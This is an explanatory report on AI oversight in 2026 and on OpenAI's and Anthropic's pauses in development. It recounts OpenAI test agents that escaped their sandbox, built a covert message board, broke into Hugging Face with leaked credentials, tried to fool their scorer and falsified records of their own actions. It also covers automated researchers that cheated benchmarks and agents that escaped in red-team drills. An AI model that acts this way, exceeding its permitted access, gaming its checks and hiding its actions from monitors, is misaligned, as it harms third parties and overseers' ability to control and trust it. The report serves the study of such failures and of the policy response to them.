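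More realistic tests may help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), an earlier AISI study, found that GPT-5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models did about as well as guessing when they had to tell realistic tests from real use. Those models are older than Astra, so evaluators may have to keep making tests more realistic as models get better at spotting them.

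### Using AI to supervise AI

AI supervisors might improve as fast as the systems they check, whereas human reviewers do not double in number or ability every few months. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of smaller models. The ten included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs and following instructions planted in the data a model processes. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which has an interest in the approach succeeding.

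For each kind of behaviour, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the smaller model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. It could not train the smaller model on a stronger model's answers, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the smaller model's general abilities. The score on each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

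share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score was a geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve.

The best method reduced the bad behaviour in all ten cases on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen, and it also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. It did not eliminate the behaviour. For example, in two comparison runs on models that give in to users, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

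The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten behaviours. Claude's best method beat the best human idea in all seven, after 6.4 hours on average and at about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. The comparison favoured Claude, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and Claude's best method was picked from roughly 150 attempts, so its win was partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and recommend that people decide what to measure, AI search for promising methods, and people then refine them.

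In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version then scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 scored 156 and 158 on an index that combines many capability tests, so the experiment shows little about supervising a far more capable system.

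Advocates of a halt argue that systems weak enough to trust may be too weak to solve alignment. These results suggest that some current systems can already do useful alignment work under supervision, at least where a benchmark defines success. Many important failures have no benchmark. Chen and colleagues warn that some may be new or rare, and that others may appear only after a system has worked for days. Researchers could test far fewer ideas against such failures, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability even if AI did most of the work.

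*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader objection that even an entirely honest AI researcher could produce a large body of work that wrongly shows the next model is safe. Much alignment research involves judgements that have no agreed test and are hard for people to check, so the work could contain systematic errors that neither the AI nor its human supervisors notice. Developers would then release a dangerous model, fully confident that it was safe. This would be worse than finding no solution, because developers who know they have failed can stop.

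Another problem is whether the supervisor can be trusted. In the Anthropic experiment, copies of Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, and other copies checked the code for rule-breaking and reviewed suspected cheating. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the AI had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that was caught, and if the model has a blind spot, its copies probably share it. The automated researchers also weren't trying hard to hide their cheating, and a more determined one might have hidden more of it.

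A developer can choose an older, weaker supervisor that it has more reason to trust, or a newer one that will notice more. A sensible way to test either one is to plant known errors and count how many it finds, but this only measures how well it detects the kinds of error someone thought to plant. Whether supervision can improve as capability grows therefore depends on how many serious failures are of kinds people already know how to look for.

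### How fast capability has grown

The best-known measure of how fast capability grows is the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. A blog review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, explains that METR paid people to attempt the tasks, averaged the times of those who succeeded and gave the same tasks to AI models. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025.

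In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, a rate that would multiply it by about seven in a year. The number of reviewers at the software company grew by half in about a year. These figures have different units, so their ratio does not measure the supervision gap. Some long tasks are quick to check. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, a 16-hour task needs about 1.6 hours of review. At the same proportion, a task seven times as long would need about 11 hours.

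The horizon is also an imprecise measure. When METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. That set is now also too easy to measure the newest models well. METR treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable and may skip some models, according to its periodically updated page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks also have answers that METR can score, so the horizon measures capability on work that is comparatively easy to supervise.

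The only figure for work that monitors cannot read is rough. AISI's tests, as OpenAI summarises them, suggest that Astra's time horizon without written reasoning may be about ten times that of earlier models. At METR's rate, the ordinary horizon would take about 14 months to grow that much. OpenAI has no plans to let customers switch the reasoning off, but the estimate implies that a model could do considerably longer tasks without leaving any reasoning for a monitor to examine.

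## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's training pauses

From 11 to 13 July 2026, about 700 AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and believed it had cut them off from the internet and from each other. It did not realise until 20 July that it was probably responsible. It then paused some of its training twice, so the episode also provides evidence about what a pause can achieve.

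Most of the detail comes from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the events and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. They had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so their report does not check the company's claims about what those safeguards would have caught.

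### From a missing file to a break-in

The trouble began with impossible tasks. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried and failed to get online through an internal service that supplied software packages. Four days later, another agent left a note on the same service asking other agents to upload a missing file if they had it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board.

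| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used the message board and reached the internet | An internal team noticed, but the leaders of the later response did not know how significant it was |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | Staff traced an alert to a hacking test and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service, having already gained administrator access to it | Staff rebuilt the service, blocked the known flaws and restarted tests on 7 July |
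| 8 July | Got back online and set up a new message board | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster | An alert led staff to begin stopping the tests |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

The July test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a specific flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some are impossible because nobody can exploit the flaw. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task.

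On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and posted them for the other agents. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's systems. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran commands on 41 servers and copied some private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it.

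On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's own systems finally exposed the agents. While investigating the alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its break-in, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

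### What the agents were trying to achieve

The agents were trying to pass the test, and within hours of setting up the July message board they had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks. But some of them had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each string, so they began looking for ways to fool the scorer.

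Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and much less to steal answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, though it also describes agents that kept attacking for days after they had found the right string. On either account, the agents gained nothing from the attack, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer.

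OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. One agent took charge of much of the work and, while it was active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to that agent. Some agents recruited others that had little time left on their own tasks, pressing them to run experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results would help the rest of the agents.

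The agents coordinated poorly at times, ignoring requests to pause and getting in the way of each other's work. Some objected to the attack. One noted that it had no authority to interfere with Hugging Face's systems and stopped, but it carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as permission. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

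### The supervision OpenAI already had

Better supervision would very probably have prevented the attack, and OpenAI already had most of the tools. It was using AI monitors to read agents' reasoning in many of its large training runs and most of its internal programming work, but had not switched them on for these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too favourable, since the company has improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

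The tests also left out safeguards that come with OpenAI's products. In preliminary experiments with the instructions and software that customers get, agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. A hundredfold reduction would cut the 700 attackers to about seven. That might still have been enough for a break-in, because a single agent found the credentials that the others later used.

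More alerts alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI had plenty of time in the six weeks before the attack but did not understand the agents' behavior well enough. On 27 June staff traced the suspicious activity to the right test, knew that agents were using the package service as a message board, and let the test continue. On 5 July they shut the service down, but they repaired the flaw without working out why agents were looking for flaws. Agents found another way to get online within about a day of the restart.

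Once the attack began, speed mattered more. Five people on duty around the clock could have kept up with the messages if each took 30 seconds to read, or about 580 hours for all 70,000. Understanding them is harder, because they are full of invented abbreviations and mean little without a record of what each agent was doing. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of computing and had to delegate much of their analysis of about 1,300 such records to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

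Since the break-in, OpenAI has set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects suspicious activity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. An hour would have been quick enough in July, when the agents took up to 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems. Agents working ten times as fast would take up to 78 minutes, which leaves little margin. At twenty times the speed, they would finish within 39 minutes, before staff were required to pause them. OpenAI eventually aims to have software shut down the most serious cases automatically.

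### The skill and persistence the attack required

A less capable model would probably not have broken into Hugging Face. The agents could use the first message board without hacking because OpenAI had given them a shared login. But to leave the test environment and get into Hugging Face's systems, they had to find and combine several flaws that the software's developers did not know about. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand and believed it was secure.

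Hacking skill doesn't fully explain what happened, though. The model that did most of the damage was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a much smaller part. OpenAI had trained the more damaging model to be highly persistent and to cooperate with other agents. Agents that could spend more time reasoning were also more likely to join the message board.

The strongest evidence here for the capability diagnosis is that the agents cooperated across separate tests although no one had told them to. If capable agents organise themselves in ways their developers never specified, developers will find it hard to design supervision in advance. But OpenAI believes the cooperation grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together. When the company reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems and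 serious cases of unauthorised communication both rose sharply as training went on. Some of this behaviour earned rewards, so the training reinforced it. Better supervision of training might have caught the problem before the July tests began.

Either remedy would probably have worked, so the choice depends on which has the smaller drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Giving up the dangerous abilities could be a much bigger drawback, because customers want the same persistence for long and difficult projects. Supervision therefore seems better in this one case.

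That comparison is less decisive across many cases, because supervision has to succeed every time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that by late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. These counts suggest that the attack on Hugging Face was not a freak event, although they include far less serious incidents.

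### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that Mythos 5 had published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta's models had also gained access to real organisations during tests.

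Weak supervision is the better explanation here. Someone checking the settings could probably have prevented the break-ins with very little effort, much as a second technician could have prevented Knight Capital's loss. Models too weak to hack anything would also have done no harm, but a developer can hardly test for hacking ability using only models that lack it. At OpenAI, checking the settings would not have been enough, because the agents exploited flaws that no one knew about.

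### A warning shot, or an overeager test-taker?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and thought it might be the last one people get. She was speaking for herself, not for METR.

Parts of the episode do resemble an attempt to take control. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found each other, divided up the work, and collected credentials and access that might be useful later. Some stopped thinking about their own tasks and worked for what they called the "swarm". All of this came from the narrow aim of passing a test. This supports MIRI's premise that almost any aim gives a system reasons to acquire resources, and it is stronger evidence than a chess program capturing pieces.

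The agents had no apparent goal beyond the test. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply on 12 July, after many of the agents' runs had ended. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' sample showed an interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained falsified entries, all small trials. But in every case the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. The agents also wrote their plans down openly, which the kind of schemer MIRI fears would presumably avoid.

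This is more reassuring about the agents' motives than about their methods, because a record that an agent has falsified to fool a scorer will also mislead a person who reads it. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the falsification attempts OpenAI observed affected the records its scorers and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the records OpenAI gave them. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing theirs, so neither report addresses the discrepancy.

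An attack can also outlast the agents that start it. On 19 July, agents that were running a different internal model and had not taken part in the original attack found material the earlier agents had left behind. They used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package service.

Some people at Hugging Face were calmer. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do, and fairly cautiously. The Record quotes the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as strongly believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Nearly all the agents already established on the message board took part in the attack. Well under a tenth of all the agents OpenAI launched joined it, but that is limited reassurance because most of those that didn't join never used the board.

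Carreira seems right about the agents' aims, but the attacker's lack of malice does little to help a company whose servers are under attack. And if an agent will break into another company for a test score, its developer cannot assume that harmless aims will keep its behavior within acceptable limits.

### The "Critical" threshold

The other reason OpenAI slowed down in August was Astra, the model that later became GPT-6 Astra, which took no part in the attack. On 7 August the company decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities.

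In the version of the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. A model at the next level down, "High", needs safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and the 2025 framework called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified good enough safeguards.

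The July agents came close to meeting the second description. OpenAI's technical report says they attacked "hardened production environments", and nobody had given them even a general instruction to do so. But hundreds of agents pooled their work to do this, whereas the framework describes what a model can do. Testing one agent at a time against a threshold could miss abilities that appear only when many cooperate.

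The framework also says OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, say publicly that it is making the change, and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These are real restrictions, but a company in a race would judge for itself whether it met them. If several developers had the same clause, each could weaken its safeguards a little in response to the others, and the least careful company would set the minimum.

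In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. So the threshold led to more safeguards and a delay but did not keep the model off the market. According to eWeek, OpenAI considers the original framework, written mostly in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

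### The August pause

OpenAI had tried a small pause before it knew about the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that showed new kinds of failure in limited internal use. Tests before deployment had missed these failures, and the company paused access to the model. The pause was useful in this case because staff had specific failures to study, which they used to design new tests.

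The later pauses were larger:

| What stopped | Trigger | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks | More secure research systems and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs and tests |
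| Training, testing and tool use by the most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days, ending on 1 October | Confidence in additional safeguards |

Immediately after the July attack, OpenAI had also stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, then decided case by case what could safely restart. By the time it announced the two-week pause on 18 August, it had strengthened the barriers around the agents, removed potentially vulnerable shared services, and begun using its own models to look for weaknesses. It also required monitoring for all training and testing that involved tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Smaller training runs continued throughout (Fortune, 2026).

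Some of these conditions are easy to check, since a company can count how much of its work has monitoring. "More evidence of alignment" is much vaguer, and OpenAI did not specify in the August announcement what evidence would be enough. The largest run was still on hold on 26 August, and OpenAI restarted it two days later. Outsiders had no published standard for judging whether the company had met its own condition.

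OpenAI paused without waiting for its competitors. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of its hacking ability. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop training models it could not control. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. So competition does not always prevent a company from pausing alone, at least for a couple of weeks and after a public embarrassment.

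### The September pause and how it ended

On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and got limited internet access. According to the Press Trust of India, it used that access to ask an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused nearly all work in which its most capable models used tools. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* gives another possible reason for the pause, the recent news that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their instructions while collecting data from US government websites.

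During the pause, OpenAI tested its own defences by setting teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

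These results suggest that the August pause was not very effective, since capable agents could still escape in much the same ways after weeks of security work. The September pause looks better because OpenAI found the security holes by searching for them, rather than by reading about them in another company's disclosure. Detection may also have improved. In July, agents had been online for 11 days before an alert led anyone to stop them, whereas OpenAI says it contained the September incident.

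OpenAI's grounds for resuming were fairly modest. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take some effort to exploit. If the next model is better at hacking, it may also find flaws that the agents in this exercise missed. OpenAI will then have to repeat the exercise with that model, inside defences the model may already be able to defeat.

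Outside evidence gives some reason for caution. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents prevent monitoring of hundreds of their actions. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. OpenAI announced the October restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, so the public could not question the decision beforehand.

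A safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, would make such decisions easier to examine. OpenAI called for safety cases in September. A safety case for the July test might have included the claim that agents could not reach the internet because their only connection was to a secure package service. The alert of 27 June would then have contradicted a written claim, and someone would have had to revise the argument or stop the test. But a safety case does little good if only the company that wrote it judges it. It could also depend on monitoring of the agents' reasoning, which had become less informative with Astra.

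The pauses were short compared with the year or two that Amodei thinks would help. At the rate METR measured, the length of task AI can complete grows by about 6% in 11 days, so even a complete stop for that long would have slowed OpenAI's progress only slightly. Eleven days was enough time to repair known flaws but hardly enough to change how a model responds to obstacles.

OpenAI faced that second problem before the September pause ended. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Stronger barriers around OpenAI's research computers would not fix this, because customers would run the model's agents on their own systems.

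## Anthropic's proposal for a speed limit on AI that improves AI

OpenAI paused its work after something went wrong or a model looked alarming, and restarted when it was satisfied with its own repairs. Dario Amodei wants the law to slow every leading developer before an accident happens. His most specific proposal would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model (one at or near the highest capability reached so far) to help build its successors. He gave his reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 and outlined the legislation in *Part 2* on 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

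### Capability outrunning safety work

Amodei writes that two things convinced him AI was moving too fast. One was the Hugging Face attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could hijack computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The other was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. He thinks this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026 and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

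Good described this loop in 1959 as an explosion. Amodei treats it as a matter of degree, in a passage that Lifland (2026) reproduces in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. At one extreme, developers have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code that filters training data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build another, with nobody intervening or understanding the work. Amodei calls this "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He says AI cannot do it yet but may be able to soon, and that any company that tried it would be acting dangerously.

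In Part 2, Amodei argues that the risk of building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and he believes the right choices can make the risk very small. His argument applies the weak-supervision explanation to how developers build AI as well as to what the finished systems do.

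Human choices clearly affect the risk, since OpenAI could have switched on monitors it already had. But Amodei offers little support for the stronger claim that choices can make the risk small. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks making it small would take many years of slower progress. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work.

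### How much AI already speeds up its own development

METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

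Press accounts were less precise. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which readers could take to mean that AI caused the whole increase. If AI caused 80% of it, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one (multiplying the causes) or 1.8 times (adding them).

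*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches, sets out other limits of the estimate. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to score. METR found the evidence from Anthropic's staff very hard to interpret, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone. However, Anthropic's own index shows Claude leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

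So METR's findings support Amodei's claim that the loop has started, but they are much weaker evidence of how close anyone is to full recursive self-improvement. Lifland and colleagues went further, and all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. As recently as August, the most bullish of them had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%, so this is a large change to base on one rough estimate about one company.

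### From a company pledge to a proposed law

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for matching safeguards to capability. Anthropic later offered to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this offer a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep.

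In July, employees of the leading developers asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures. He strongly endorsed the request but pointed out that it was for mechanisms to use later, not for a slowdown now. Even someone who thought the current pace was fine could therefore sign the letter.

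The letter also left the length of any delay open. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets "pacing the frontier" as controlling when AI above a given level of capability appears in a country or in the world, so a delay of either one month or thirty years would count. Amodei means something narrower. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so, while training continues.

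His September essay proposed three steps towards this:

- companies admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work among the staff with much the same access;
- developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress;
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Similarly, bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In October, when METR was already working inside the company, Anthropic agreed to let it assess its models and safety practices. Companies may need government help with the second step, because some agreements between competitors to slow down could be illegal.

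Part 2 turns the plan into five principles for a US law. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) describes the principles in detail. The law would apply to companies with models at or near the frontier.

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before they release it. They would have to publish serious incidents.
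2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. Officials could block a release, or a company's internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Companies would have to give independent experts access close to that of an employee, so that they could check whether safety practices work as described.
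4. **A waiting period.** Companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend this.
5. **Safety standards that rise with capability.** Officials could block the training or use of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fifth principle would make something like Anthropic's abandoned pledge a legal duty for all leading developers. A company could then comply without losing customers to a rival that did not.

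Internal use matters because customers never used the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The waiting period would probably not have stopped that attack, because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, not using them to improve a new model. An embedded evaluator with the authority to ask why the monitors were off might have stopped it.

### Capability thresholds or limits on computing power

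Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research, because inspectors can count chips. To apply Amodei's fifth principle, officials would have to measure a model's capability and safety, then decide whether its safety had improved enough to match its capability. There is no accepted method for doing this. Astra often suspected that it was being tested, and OpenAI's agents acted together in ways that testing one agent at a time could miss.

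The threshold rule does have the clear advantage of rewarding safety research, because a company that improves its safeguards may carry on. A limit on computing power slows a careful company as much as a careless one, and it becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with the same chips.

Lifland expects government decisions to block dangerous models to be contested, but he accepts that governments should have this power because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work. A government could also combine the two rules by capping computing power while researchers work out how to judge safety, then relying more on thresholds.

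### What a waiting period does to the rate of progress

If the wait adds its full length to the time it takes to build each generation of models, then

generations per year = 365 / (days to build a generation + days of waiting)

| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

When a generation takes 30 days, a 14-day wait cuts the number per year from about 12 to 8, and a 60-day wait cuts it to 4. When a generation takes 180 days, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by only 8%. The wait therefore slows development little while people do most of the work, but restricts it much more if AI takes over and generations get shorter. A 60-day wait would allow no more than about six generations a year, however fast the AI worked.

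Suppose the first generation takes 180 days and each one after it takes 20% less time than the last. The first five generations take about 605 days, and the next five take about 198. A 60-day wait after each generation would add 300 days to each period, making the first about 1.5 times as long and the second about 2.5 times as long.

All of this overstates the effect, because researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait. Suppose the old model lets a team work 1.4 times as fast as it could without AI, and the new one would let it work 1.5 times as fast. In 60 days, the team would do the equivalent of 84 days' unaided work with the old model and 90 with the new one. It could make up the six-day difference in four days with the new model, so a 60-day wait would delay it by four days. If the new model doubled the team's speed compared with the old one, the same wait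 would delay it by 30 days.

Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the overall effect in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. In their model, artificial superintelligence (ASI) would arrive about four months later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait. Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two. Using the same group's modelling, Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

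These figures are not independent, and Lifland describes his own as highly uncertain. They also rest on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could try to avoid the wait by dividing one large advance into several small ones.

The wait would also give people time to study a new model before it influenced the next one, but the value of that time would depend on how they used it. OpenAI's six weeks of warning before the July attack, for example, did little good.

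### What Anthropic has done on its own

Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of the wait. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. It may use the model for safety and security work once it has confirmed this is safe. The Straits Times reported that the company may lengthen the period over time.

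The two kinds of research are not always easy to tell apart. A tool that finds errors in a training run could make the next model both safer and more capable. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could decide such cases, but Tech Trenches notes that he does not say whether anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of what the model did during them.

The company also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a very large body of data. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if not satisfied by January.

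Anthropic used the time for several other changes:

- It moved dozens of technical staff to safety, security and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others.
- It began to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.
- It reviewed the data and the practice tasks that it trains models on.
- It fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

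The number of fixes is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were. Moving staff is a more convincing sign of commitment, because it takes people away from work that would have improved the company's products.

Smaller-scale research continued during the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei accepted, in a note to the essay, that this research would make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it. Lifland's modelling suggests it would make up for most of the delay. He estimates that postponing one pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is a little higher.

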